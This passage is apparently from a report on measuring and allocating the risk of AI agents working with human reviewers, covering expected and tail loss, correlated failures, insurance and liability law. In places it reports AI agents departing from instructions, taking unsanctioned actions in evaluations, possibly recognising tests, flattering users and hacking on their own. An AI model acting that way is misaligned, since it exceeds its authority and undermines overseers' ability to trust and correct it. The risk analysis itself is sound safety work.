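"Departure" here has to mean a goal-directed departure, because the pair's risk already includes accidental ones, such as an unauthorised commitment that the reviewer fails to stop, and counting them in both terms would inflate the total. "Acting alone" means that the analyst doesn't apply the reviewer's ordinary catch rate but still counts safeguards that don't depend on the reviewer, such as a bank's limit on payments.

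Suppose the payments company expects to lose 2,000 francs in a month when the agent follows its instructions, and 400,000 francs in a month when it departs from them. The company could ask its bank to limit the agent's payments so that a departure could cost at most 50,000 francs. All the figures are invented.

| Chance of a departure in a month | Added by departures | Total expected loss | Total with the limit |
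|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 4 | 2,004 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40 | 2,040 | 2,005 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 400 | 2,398 | 2,048 |
| 1 in 100 | 4,000 | 5,980 | 2,480 |

At the two lowest probabilities, the company would do better to focus on ordinary errors. At one in 100, departures account for two thirds of the expected loss. The company may not know which probability applies, but the bank's limit removes seven eighths of the added loss in every row. The independent-actor model can therefore be useful even when nobody knows how often departures happen, because it draws attention to how much damage one departure could do.

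The company should calculate the total separately for each kind of work. An impossible task probably makes a departure more likely. Broad access and weak monitoring probably do too, and they also make a departure more damaging. Multiplying an average probability by an average loss would therefore underestimate the risk, as it did for the tired principal earlier.

### Estimating the chance of a departure

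Goal-directed departures are rare enough that most tests find none. When Järviniemi and colleagues first built their simulations, they typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour. But even if the true rate were 1%, a company would see no departures in 300 independent runs about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So 300 clean runs support only the claim that the rate is probably below 1%. To claim a rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the company would need about 30,000 clean runs.

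When a behaviour is rare, researchers often change the test until it appears, as Järviniemi and colleagues did. The resulting rate partly reflects how hard they searched, so Järviniemi and colleagues report how much the behaviour changes when one feature of the situation changes, and make no claim about how common it is. Such comparisons can still help a company reduce a risk it can't measure. An explicit instruction not to act in ways people would disapprove of was one of the four features with the largest effects, and it is very easy to add.

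A rate measured in one setting can be badly wrong in another. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of AISI's runs. If ordinary product settings reduced that by a factor of 100, as OpenAI found for a different behaviour, the rate would be 0.2%. That figure is an illustration rather than an estimate, because nobody has shown that the factor carries over to another developer's model. The true rate could also be higher than a test suggests if the agent can tell that it is being tested, or if some unsanctioned actions go unnoticed. After its incident, AISI began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that it might have missed.

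Analysts should therefore report the departure term as a range and state the conditions it depends on. For the payments company, 300 simulated months without a departure would support an upper limit of one in 100 a month, provided the simulations used the same permissions, instructions and model version as the real work. The simulations set no lower limit. The company could report that departures add between almost nothing and 4,000 francs a month, or at most 500 with the bank's limit in place. It should also give the departure rate at which the conclusion changes. Without the bank's limit, departures cost more than ordinary errors if they happen more often than about once in 200 months.

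Replacing the range with a single middle value would understate the expected loss. If the company thinks the four rows of the table are equally likely, departures add an average of about 1,100 francs a month, and 90% of that comes from the last row. A value halfway down the table would give only 40 to 400 francs. Most of the expected loss comes from the possibility that departures are much more common than the company hopes, so the upper limit is the first thing to improve.

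## Choosing risk metrics for one pair and for many

The payments company can now estimate how many wrong payments go out and give a range for how often its agent departs from its instructions. It still has to choose which figures to report, because a team leader comparing two ways of reviewing payments needs a different figure from a finance director deciding how much cash to keep in reserve.

The examples for one pair all use the same invented figures. As in the worse of the earlier cases, the agent prepares 1,000 payments a month and gets ten wrong, and the reviewer catches half of the errors. Each of the five wrong payments that go out costs the company 2,000 francs, so routine errors cost 10,000 francs a month. In one month out of 10,000, the agent departs from its instructions and the company loses 5 million francs, as much as routine errors cost in nearly 42 years. These losses are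 larger than the earlier ones, which makes the differences between metrics easier to see.

### Failure rates and the pair effect

The simplest metric is the number of joint failures divided by the number of tasks or hours. Here it is 5 / 1,000, or 0.5% per payment. If the agent works 200 hours a month, that is one failure every 40 hours. An analyst can use the rate to compare different agents or different review arrangements on the same work. To calculate it, the analyst needs a record of every task and every failure, including errors that suppliers report weeks later.

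The failure rate per payment can fall while the rate per hour rises. Suppose a faster agent prepares 4,000 payments in the same 200 hours, and 0.25% of them go out wrong. The rate per payment has halved, but the company now has ten failures a month instead of five. The rate per payment shows whether the new agent handles each payment more reliably, while the monthly total shows how many mistakes the staff will have to correct.

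A rate per task is also hard to interpret if tasks differ in length. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, start from the probability *h* that any one step is harmful. Over *T* steps,

P(at least one harmful step) = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

If *h* is 0.4%, a 12-step task has a 4.7% chance of containing a harmful step, and a 24-step task has a 9.2% chance. Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling the number of steps more than doubles the risk when *h* is small, but their formula gives slightly less than double.

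Failure rates weight every failure equally, so if the company counts a departure as one more failure, its monthly average rises from 5 to 5.0001.

The pair effect helps with a different decision, which is whether to combine the person and the agent at all:

Pair effect = result of the pair − result of its better member alone

In the earlier example, the reviewer got three payments in 1,000 wrong when preparing them by hand. The pair effect is therefore −0.2 percentage points if they catch half of the agent's errors, and +0.1 if they catch 80%. Measuring this effect requires the three-condition experiment described earlier. A pair with a negative effect may still be worth using, because preparing every payment by hand might take the reviewer three times as long. The pair effect also doesn't account for the size of the errors.

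### Expected loss

The expected loss adds up every possible loss multiplied by its probability, or by its average number of occurrences if it can happen more than once in a month:

E[L] = Σ pᵢxᵢ = 5 × 2,000 + 0.0001 × 5,000,000 = 10,500 francs a month

This figure is useful for setting budgets and comparing the cost of precautions. By this measure, eliminating departures is worth 500 francs a month, the same as preventing one wrong payment every four months. That comparison is reasonable for a bank that could pay 5 million francs and stay in business, but poor for a company that would go bankrupt, because the company would not survive to have the good months that are supposed to balance the bad one.

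Insurers base premiums on expected loss. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) calculate this by multiplying the cost of an incident by its probability per unit of use and the amount of use, then adjusting for the system's design, the sector and the chance that many customers will claim at once. They suggest estimating costs from similar incidents without AI and from red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail as badly as possible. Until there are enough claims to show how often agents fail, insurers can estimate the probability from simulated tasks. Logs of agent activity would measure use better than a company's revenue, because one firm may run a single document summariser while another of the same size runs a fleet of customer-service agents.

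Analysts can badly underestimate expected loss if they multiply the averages of quantities that rise together. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of a customer-service agent, an attack makes harmful actions more likely, makes the damage harder to undo and extends what the agent can reach. Multiplying the three averages gives an expected loss of $838 per customer session, but simulating the quantities together gives $1,775. The parameters are illustrative, so the size of the gap isn't evidence about real agents. The gap has the same cause as in the earlier example of the tired principal.

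### Rare, very large losses

The company could instead report the probability of losing more than a stated amount:

P(L > ℓ)

*L* is the month's loss, and *ℓ* is an amount the company chooses in advance, such as the most it could pay without borrowing. Suppose *ℓ* is 1 million francs. Routine errors would have to exceed 500 in one month to cost that much, so nearly all of the probability that *L* exceeds *ℓ* comes from departures. That probability is one in 10,000 a month, or about 1.2% over ten years. A finance director can use it to decide on reserves and insurance. It doesn't measure how far the loss would exceed *ℓ*, so it would be the same if a departure cost 50 million francs.

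Financial firms often fix the probability and report the loss, a figure known as value at risk. The payments company's monthly value at risk is 22,000 francs, meaning that it loses more than that in at most 1% of months. The figure is the same with or without departures, because they are much rarer than one month in 100. Insurers consider rarer losses, and Trout and colleagues want AI scenarios to include estimates of the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years. Even the 250-year figure would leave out this departure, which has a 0.12% chance of happening in any year, or about once in 830 years.

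The tail loss is the average loss in the worst fraction of cases, which makes it sensitive to both the probability and the size of a disaster:

Tail loss(α) = average of L over the worst fraction α of months

At α = 1%, the worst 100 of 10,000 months would on average include one departure. The other 99 have unusually many routine errors and cost about 24,000 francs each. The average cost of all 100 is about 74,000 francs.

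| Monthly metric | Routine errors only | With departures |
|---|---|---|
| Joint failures | 5 | 5.0001 |
| Expected loss | 10,000 francs | 10,500 francs |
| Loss exceeded in at most 1% of months | 22,000 francs | 22,000 francs |
| Chance of losing over 1 million francs | Practically zero | 1 in 10,000 |
| Tail loss, worst 1% of months | 24,000 francs | 74,000 francs |
| Tail loss, worst 0.1% of months | 28,000 francs | 526,000 francs |

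The routine figures assume that errors occur independently. Only the last three rows give a finance director reason to worry about departures. The tail loss depends heavily on the chosen fraction, so a report is of little use unless it gives both.

It also needs data the company doesn't have. A hundred months of records would contain about one month from the worst 1%, and almost certainly no departure. The analyst has to estimate the departure's probability and cost from tests and judgement, and the result is only as reliable as those estimates. If the probability were one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the tail loss for the worst 1% of months would be over 520,000 francs. The company should report the tail loss as a range, as it did for the departure term.

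Nagaraj and Lee show that the choice between value at risk and tail loss can reverse a decision. Without safeguards, their simulated agent has a 99% value at risk of about $17,000 per session and a tail loss of about $166,000. The worst 1% of sessions account for about 94% of the expected loss. As the researchers added human review and ways of reversing actions, the value at risk fell below their limit of $2,500, so a company that looked only at that metric would have approved the design. The tail loss stayed above the limit because the agent could still make irreversible transfers of around $80,000.

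### Time needed and time available

The last metric shows whether a person can stop a particular kind of action before it takes effect:

P(time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time available)

Comparing average response times with a deadline can hide the days when staff may respond too late. Suppose the bank lets the company cancel a payment within 60 minutes. Staff usually notice an alert after 10 minutes, take 15 to decide and need 20 to reach the bank, for a total of 45 minutes. If nobody looks at the alerts for an hour on one day in five, the company can't rely on cancellation on those days.

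The data come from alert logs and timed drills, and a drill needs to include the time before anyone notices the problem. A drill that re-created the AI Security Institute's incident but started at the alarm would have measured only the final hour and missed the three days before it.

Nagaraj and Lee connect timing to the size of the loss. They define recoverability as the probability of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the probability of repairing it once detected. If these are 80% and 75%, the company can reverse 60% of wrong payments. The average cost of a 2,000-franc error then falls to 800 francs, assuming a reversal recovers the full amount.

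Nagaraj and Lee prove that detection and reversal cannot bring the tail loss from irreversible harm within an acceptable limit. The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. That holds for an instant transfer but not for one that waits for approval, so the result no longer applies if a company adds a delay and the reviewer uses it to check the transfer.

*AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports a warning from the insurance broker Lockton that autonomous transactions could change underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective.

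| Metric | Decision it serves | Data it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint failures / tasks or hours | Comparing agents or ways of reviewing | Counts of tasks and of failures, including those found late | Gives small and ruinous failures the same weight |
| Pair effect: pair's result − better member's result | Whether to combine the person and the agent | Results for each alone and for the two together | Leaves out cost, time and the size of errors |
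| Expected loss: Σ pᵢxᵢ | Budgets, prices and the value of precautions | The probability and cost of each kind of loss | Makes a rare disaster look like a minor expense |
| Chance of exceeding a limit: P(L > ℓ) | Reserves, insurance and whether the company could survive | The probability of losses above the limit | Doesn't show how far above the limit a loss could go |
| Tail loss: average of the worst fraction α | Limits on authority and protection against disasters | The probability and size of extreme losses | Depends on the chosen fraction and on events nobody has observed |
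| P(time needed < time available) | Whether to count a person as a safeguard | Alert logs, full drills and cancellation deadlines | Assumes people will use the time they have |

### What a risk score can rank

Many schemes for assessing agents produce a score instead of a probability or a sum of money. *AURA* scores an action from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as consent, privacy and reversibility. It then takes a weighted average and multiplies it by 100:

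γ = 100 × (u₁s₁ + u₂s₂ + … + uₙsₙ) / (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

Each *s* is the score on one dimension, averaged over the relevant contexts, and each *u* is the importance someone has given that dimension. Under the sample thresholds, the agent may carry out actions that score below 30 automatically, actions that score from 30 to 60 need some safeguard, and actions that score higher go to a person. In the worked example, a web agent is about to submit personal details to an untrusted site. This action scores 0.80 for consent, 0.72 for autonomy and 0.55 for reversibility, and 58 overall, so the agent has to confirm the email address and verify the user's identity before it submits the form.

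The score can rank actions if the same scorer has judged them on the same dimensions with the same weights. A company with 500 kinds of agent action could use it to decide which 20 to study first. But a score of 58 does not mean a 58% chance of harm, and an action that scores 58 isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 29. Nobody has counted how often actions with either score cause harm.

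An action that scores 0.8 on one dimension and 0.3 on another gets 55 if both dimensions count equally. If the company doubles the weight of the first dimension, the score rises to 63 and the action goes to a person for approval, even though its likelihood of causing harm hasn't changed.

Averaging can also hide a serious danger. Suppose an action scores 1 for reversibility, meaning nobody could undo it, and 0.05 on nine other dimensions with equal weights. Its overall score is 14.5, low enough for automatic approval. *AURA* partly addresses this by also calculating how unevenly the risk is spread and recommending a review of the outliers when a low average hides a high score. An analyst should never use the average alone. Scores are also capped at 1, so a loss the company could survive and one ten times larger may both get the maximum.

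Ranking frameworks record less detail. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a table with a row for each scenario and a column for each indicator, such as privacy or whether anyone can audit the action. The analyst ticks the cells that apply and assigns each scenario a risk level. The level determines the response, which is to avoid the highest risks, transfer high ones to someone else, reduce low ones and accept the lowest. This is quick and makes people discuss every scenario. But a tick doesn't record how often something happens or how much it costs, so five wrong payments a month and a 5-million-franc departure could get the same ticks. Mo and colleagues offer mathematical models, such as Bayesian networks, as an alternative, and it seems sensible to use the ranking to choose which scenarios to model.

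A company could estimate the probability of harm for a given score by checking past scores against outcomes. If 12 out of 1,000 actions scoring between 50 and 60 caused harm, the rate for that band would be about 1.2%. The company would have to repeat this check whenever it changed the model, the weights or the review process.

Metrics in francs also depend on value judgements. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible way to convert a leaked customer record into a sum of money or a breach of regulations. They recommend a separate limit for each kind of harm, which at least keeps a small financial loss from hiding a large leak.

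### Many pairs that use the same model

A common-cause failure is a set of failures with one origin. Trout and colleagues recall that in 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o to make it more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because many users found it sycophantic. One decision had changed the model for everyone who used it. Such a change can also affect both members of a pair, because an agent's flattery may make its principal less likely to question it.

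To see what a shared origin does to the total, suppose that *N* pairs each fail with probability *p* in a given month. The average number of failures is *Np*, whether or not the failures are related. The variance, which measures how far the number tends to be from its average, does depend on that. Each pair contributes p(1 − p). If the correlation between any two pairs' failures is ρ, each of the N(N − 1) ordered combinations of two pairs contributes another ρp(1 − p). The total is

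Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With 10,000 pairs and a monthly failure probability of 0.001 per pair, the average is 10 failures a month. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 3. With a correlation of only 0.01 between pairs' failures, it rises to about 32.

Even a correlation of 0.01 matters when failures are this rare. It means that if one pair fails, the chance that another given pair also fails is about 1.1% instead of 0.1%. There are also nearly 50 million combinations of two pairs, so a small effect on each adds up.

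Adding more pairs doesn't solve the problem. If a million pairs failed independently, the average would be 1,000 failures and the standard deviation about 32, or 3% of the average. With a correlation of 0.01 between the pairs' failures, the standard deviation would be about 3,160, still more than three times the average.

The standard deviation doesn't show how many failures to expect in a bad month. All three cases below average 10 failures, and the last two both have a correlation of 0.01.

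| Cause of failures among 10,000 pairs | Ordinary month | Bad month | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | About 10 | More than 20, about once in 600 months | 3 |
| A mild shared flaw | 0 | About 110, once in 11 months | 32 |
| A severe shared flaw | About 9 | About 1,010, once in 1,000 months | 32 |

Someone who studied a single pair would find the same failure probability, 0.001, in every row. For catastrophic risk, the difference between the rows matters more than this probability. Ten companies with a payments problem can get help from their banks and pay their suppliers a few days late. If a thousand have the problem in the same week, the banks may not have enough staff to reverse the transfers, and suppliers waiting for money may fail to pay others. Total harm can therefore grow faster than the number of failures.

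A severe shared flaw is also hard to find in past data. Ten years of monthly records would have an 89% chance of containing no bad month, and the failures would look independent until one occurred. So the analyst has to look for shared causes directly, by listing which pairs use the same model, tools, instructions and review software.

Human reviewers reduce the damage but don't make the failures independent. If a flawed update led all 10,000 agents to propose a wrong payment, and each reviewer had an 80% chance of catching it, about 2,000 would still go out at the same time. If the flaw also made the payments look more convincing, reviewers would miss more of them.

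Nagaraj and Lee simulated a smaller version. One agent alone would need a reserve of $2,245, set at the 99% level, to cover the financial losses it could recover from. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, the reserve falls to $153 per agent, because small losses for some agents tend to offset large losses for others. If all 256 use the same model, the reserve is $782 per agent. The figures are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee chose how strongly the shared factor correlates the agents' losses. Nobody seems to have measured that correlation for real pairs, although it determines whether the reserve should be closer to $153 or $782.

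### Why insurers worry about accumulated losses

Insurance works because most customers don't claim at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers the 10,000 pairs above and can pay 50 claims a month. If failures are independent, it will practically never run out of money. With the mild shared flaw, it is about 60 claims short once in 11 months. With the severe one, it is 960 claims short once in 1,000 months. If the insurer charged each customer the expected loss, it would collect the same premium in all three cases.

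Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has made the same point about real policies. He said insurers could handle a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*.

Trout and colleagues call this accumulation risk and divide it into three kinds. The first is a single point of failure, where many customers depend on one supplier. Trout and colleagues estimate that three companies provide about 80% of the foundation models in use. The second is a correlated loss, where an outside event affects separate systems at once. For example, one court ruling could make thousands of companies liable for their agents' actions, even without a technical fault. The third is a systemic loss, which arises when agents affect one another.

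Insurers can limit their losses from storms by covering buildings in different regions. This works less well for AI models because the same flaw can affect every industry and country that uses them, as the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns in a report described in Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) says that an AI model's failure is harder to model than an ordinary correlated loss because it needs no outside trigger and has no obvious scale of severity. Buying from several software vendors may not help either, because they may build on the same underlying model, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out about insurers' own systems.

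Trout and colleagues judge that accumulation risk from AI is currently low or manageable through exclusions, though they expect it to grow quickly. They note that the major providers offer several families of models that fail in different ways, and that most application developers keep a backup from another provider. The backup helps if a model stops working, but probably much less if the model keeps working and makes subtle mistakes that nobody notices. Several of these researchers work for insurers or brokers, and the lead author's company specialises in underwriting AI. They therefore have an interest in a larger market for this insurance, which makes their admission that the present risk is low more persuasive.

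For now, insurers mostly limit what they cover. According to Trout and colleagues, they exclude some kinds of loss, such as large-scale outages at model providers, and cap policies at tens of millions of dollars. Artzt and deVadoss report that since 1 January 2026, the standard liability form in most of the United States has allowed insurers to exclude generative AI, and that most large insurers have adopted that wording or something broader. The chief executive of the broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

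The payments company therefore can't assume that insurance would pay for its 5-million-franc departure. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* adds that many cyber policies are written for security events such as unauthorised access, but an agent can cause a loss while using access that the company deliberately gave it. If the company's policy doesn't cover such a loss, it should calculate its tail loss as though it had no insurance.

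### When adding up pairs gives the wrong total

Correlation between pairs' losses makes the total less predictable without changing its expected value. If an analyst has measured each pair's expected loss under the conditions in which it operates, adding the figures gives the expected total. The sum is wrong when the losses depend on interactions or shared limits that were absent during measurement, or when two pairs report the same loss.

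One person may run hundreds of agents. Suppose the payments reviewer can properly check 1,000 payments a month and misses 20% of the errors in them. With one agent, two of its ten wrong payments go out. With 100 such agents, the reviewer can check only 1% of the 100,000 payments, so by the earlier formula they approve 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 99.2% of the 1,000 wrong ones. As a result, 992 wrong payments go out, almost five times the 200 an analyst would get by multiplying the one-agent result by 100. Testing one agent at a time misses this because each agent gets the reviewer's full attention. A mistake in the person's instructions would also reach every agent at once. The analyst should treat the person and all 100 agents as one system and measure how they perform at full load.

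The sum can also fail when agents with different principals deal with each other. Suppose a supplier's agent reads a forged email and updates the supplier's bank details. The payments company's agent notices the change and checks with the supplier's agent, which confirms it. Each agent follows a sensible procedure, and testing either pair with a reliable counterparty would find nothing wrong, because the loss comes from the connection between the two pairs.

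Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that connected components can amplify, weaken or cancel one another's effects. In their example of amplification, an employee tells a company's support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. One component retrieves messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and the result is a formal report. But interactions can also reduce losses. If a supplier's agent notices a duplicate payment and returns it, adding up the two companies' separate error rates would overstate the loss.

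There is little evidence on such interactions. Reid and colleagues' report on governed multi-agent systems covers agents that belong to one organisation, such as personnel, IT and finance agents setting up a new employee, and leaves agents under separate control to future work. Trout and colleagues expect that no more than 50 people worldwide study failures among interacting agents full time. Until there is more evidence, an analyst can add up expected losses for pairs that work separately, but needs to test or simulate connected pairs together. The payments company could start with its largest suppliers, by checking whether a false change of bank details gets past both sides.

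## Dividing the combined risk among person, company and developer

Suppose the payments agent prepares a transfer of 50,000 francs to a fraudster and the reviewer approves it. The company loses the money and still owes the real supplier. It could blame the reviewer, the managers who gave one person too many payments to check, the firm that sold it the agent, or the developer that trained the model. None of the metrics so far shows how to divide responsibility among them, because they measure how much harm the pair does, not who caused it or who should pay for it.

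### Splitting a joint harm with the Shapley value

Game theory has a formula for dividing a joint result, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. It gives each participant the average amount they add across every order in which the participants could join. Suppose, with invented figures, that the expected harm is 1 million francs a year with the person alone, zero with the agent alone and 5 million with the two together.

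| Who joins first | Added by the person (millions) | Added by the agent (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| The person | 1 | 4 |
| The agent | 5 | 0 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 3 | 2 |

The person's share is 3 million and the agent's is 2 million. Each share is the harm that party would do alone plus half of the extra 4 million.

The equal split of the extra 4 million is a convention and doesn't show that the person and the agent each caused half. One of Shapley's conditions is that participants who add the same amounts must get the same share. Neither the person nor the agent can produce any of the extra 4 million without the other, so each gets half. Removing the agent would prevent 4 million of the harm, and removing the person would prevent all 5 million. Those figures add up to 9 million because they count the 4 million that required both twice. Giving the person anything from 1 to 5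 million, and the agent the rest, would fit the three measurements just as well.

The measurements also omit most of what a judge would want to know. The shares are 3 and 2 whether the person is a thief who told the agent to steal or an honest bookkeeper whose agent left out the warning signs.

The person's share also depends on who is counted as a participant. An agent can't pay anyone, so suppose the analyst replaces it with the developer that trained the model and the company that runs it, both of which are necessary for the extra harm. The 4 million of extra harm is then split three ways instead of two, and the person's share falls from 3 million to 2.33 million, although they did nothing different.

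Shapley shares could still be a sensible default for two companies that want to agree in advance how to split losses without arguing about fault. But they are a poor guide to prevention. Removing the agent would save 4 million a year, twice its share, so the analyst should value a precaution by comparing the harm with and without it.

Courts rarely divide harm this finely. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) write that when a system combines agents from several providers, a court could charge each provider for its contribution to the harm, but that courts dislike doing so because the contributions are hard to estimate. When courts can't separate the causes, they instead apply joint and several liability, which makes each party liable for the full amount. In the example, the victim could recover all 5 million from any party able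 to pay it.

### When a principal pays for an agent's acts

The law of agency has attributed the acts of agents to their principals for centuries, but judges had people in mind. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* quotes the standard American definition, under which agency arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents.

For contracts, the main issue is authority. An agent's agreement binds the principal if the principal authorised it, and usually also if the principal's own conduct gave the other side good reason to believe the agent had authority. For example, a shop that puts someone behind the till can't cancel a sale because the cashier broke an instruction the customer never heard.

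For harm outside contracts, the main rule is vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for another's wrong even if the first was not at fault. Employers are vicariously liable for their employees, but only for wrongs committed within the scope of the job. They are generally not liable for independent contractors, who decide for themselves how to do the work. If a delivery driver hits someone after leaving the route to buy lunch, the employer probably still pays, because lawyers consider this a "detour", a minor departure from the job. If the driver has taken the van away for the weekend, that is a "frolic", a venture of the driver's own, and the employer is not vicariously liable.

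An AI agent probably doesn't count as an agent in this sense. The law firm Dickinson Wright points out in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. On that view, a company can't claim that its software went on a frolic, because a tool has no ventures of its own. Similarly, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, an "electronic agent" can bind its user to a contract even if no human reviewed it. If such a rule had governed the Davos sponsorship, Heyneman would probably have been bound even though he was asleep.

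The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. International Business Times Australia's *AI Safety for Business* describes it. The airline's website chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held Air Canada responsible because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

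Lawyers often cite Moffatt v. Air Canada, but it proves fairly little about agents. It came from a small-claims tribunal whose rulings bind only the parties. The chatbot also gave wrong information on a subject the airline had deployed it to discuss, so the tribunal didn't have to decide who is liable when software takes an action its operator never wanted.

### Yao's map from interactions to legal rules

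Yao proposes choosing the legal rule based on which of the three types of interaction described earlier took place. Joint planning is divided further by who sets the direction.

| Interaction | Closest existing rule | Who would usually pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | Product defects and failure to warn | The maker, if the tool was defective |
| Joint planning, where the person sets the goal | Independent contractors | The developer or deploying company, with part of the fault going to a user who knowingly gave the agent broad authority |
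| Joint planning, where the agent gives advice | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The professional if the software made its uncertainty clear, and the developer if it hid it |
| Autonomous drift | Frolic and detour | The developer, under strict product liability |

Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes, even if the maker was careful. In the Davos case, Yao would look at whether the software had spending caps or a confirmation step before it committed its user to a large payment. If it had neither, the developer, tool provider or deployer might be liable.

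The contractor comparison is useful because it directs attention to who controlled the steps. But a victim can't sue the agent as they could a human contractor, so Yao treats the developer or deployer like a firm that gave a contractor dangerous tools without restrictions. That may well be good policy, though it doesn't follow from the ordinary contractor rule.

The comparison could also reward users for giving vague instructions. A user who asks only for a speaking slot controls fewer of the steps than one who spells them out, and so would bear less liability. Köbis and colleagues found that people cheated far more when they could set a general goal than when they had to write explicit rules, so the law should be slow to encourage vague instructions. Assigning part of the fault to users who knowingly grant broad authority helps only if a court can tell what they knew.

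The last row of the table conflicts with the Restatement's position. Yao's rule frees a user from liability when the agent drifts, but a user whose agent is legally a tool remains liable. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions. For now, a company estimating its own losses should assume that it will be liable for whatever its agent does, and should not count on recovering anything from the developer.

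### Where agency law fits poorly, and what the delegating company owes

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* identifies three long-standing agency problems that also arise with AI agents: the agent knows things the principal doesn't, has discretion, and may not be loyal. In one example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are acceptable, when the agent must report back, or whether it may delegate work to other agents. A human agent would face the same gaps, but usually has some idea of what the law and the trade allow, and has a reputation and savings to lose.

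Incentive pay doesn't work on AI agents, and monitoring them can be hard. Kolt argues that enforcement may also fail on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and operate at unprecedented speed and scale. The definition of agency fits AI agents poorly because it requires the agent's consent. Gabison and Xian conclude that current agents can't form a genuine agency relationship, and that their providers may therefore face liability they haven't considered.

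Congress could impose some of the missing duties directly. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A draft summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) describes a duty for agents to act loyally towards their user and limits on developers' commercial use of the user's data. A duty of loyalty would help a shopper whose agent favoured its developer's business partners. It would not protect people outside the pair, because a loyal agent can still harm them.

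A company's own carelessness is a simpler basis for liability, because a court doesn't have to decide what kind of thing the agent is. Gabison and Xian describe claims for negligent selection, which means choosing an agent without reasonable checks, and negligent supervision, which means failing to monitor it reasonably. The standard of supervision rises with the stakes, so an agent that designs a public library and orders the building materials needs closer supervision than one that books a holiday. A payments company that gave one reviewer 100,000 payments a month would have trouble defending its supervision.

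The provider's liability depends partly on whether the agent is a product or a service. Courts usually apply strict liability to products, while a service provider is normally liable only if it was negligent. Software has features of both, and its classification varies with the facts. The two standards may differ less in practice, because a court that can't see inside a complex system may infer carelessness from the harm itself.

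Gabison and Xian also draw on the economic principle that liability should fall on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply, which leads to a different division from Shapley's. A bank limit costs the payments company little and only the company can ask for one, so it should bear the losses that a limit would have prevented. Only the developer can correct a tendency that came from training. This gives each party a reason to take the precautions it is best placed to take, though working out who could have acted most cheaply may be as hard as working out who caused what.

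Gabison and Xian's analysis relies on hypothetical cases. They assumed that systems of a hundred or more agents would remain mostly a subject for academic research, but the later Hugging Face incident involved more than a thousand agents.

### The position in the United States in late 2026

California's AB 316 became law in October 2025. As the news site Forkast describes it, the law prevents developers and users from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Yao notes that the statute rules this out as a standalone defence but doesn't specify how to divide responsibility between user and developer. A company can presumably still argue that it took reasonable care or that someone else was more at fault.

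The main US federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent hacks someone on its own. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and no one would be liable. Two lawsuits may test how far existing law reaches. According to Dickinson Wright, a non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws, and Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

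Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to close this gap. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains that the bill would extend the hacking statute to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. After the incidents of 2026, a leading developer would struggle to claim it had no reason to know that its agent could hack.

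The bill had not passed when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November. It is also unclear whose recklessness counts. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley speaks of users who deploy agents recklessly, but the later summary refers to an agent that acts recklessly. Only the second reading would cover a careful company whose agent acts recklessly. Either way, the bill deals with hacking, so it would not apply to an unwanted sponsorship or a payment to the wrong supplier.

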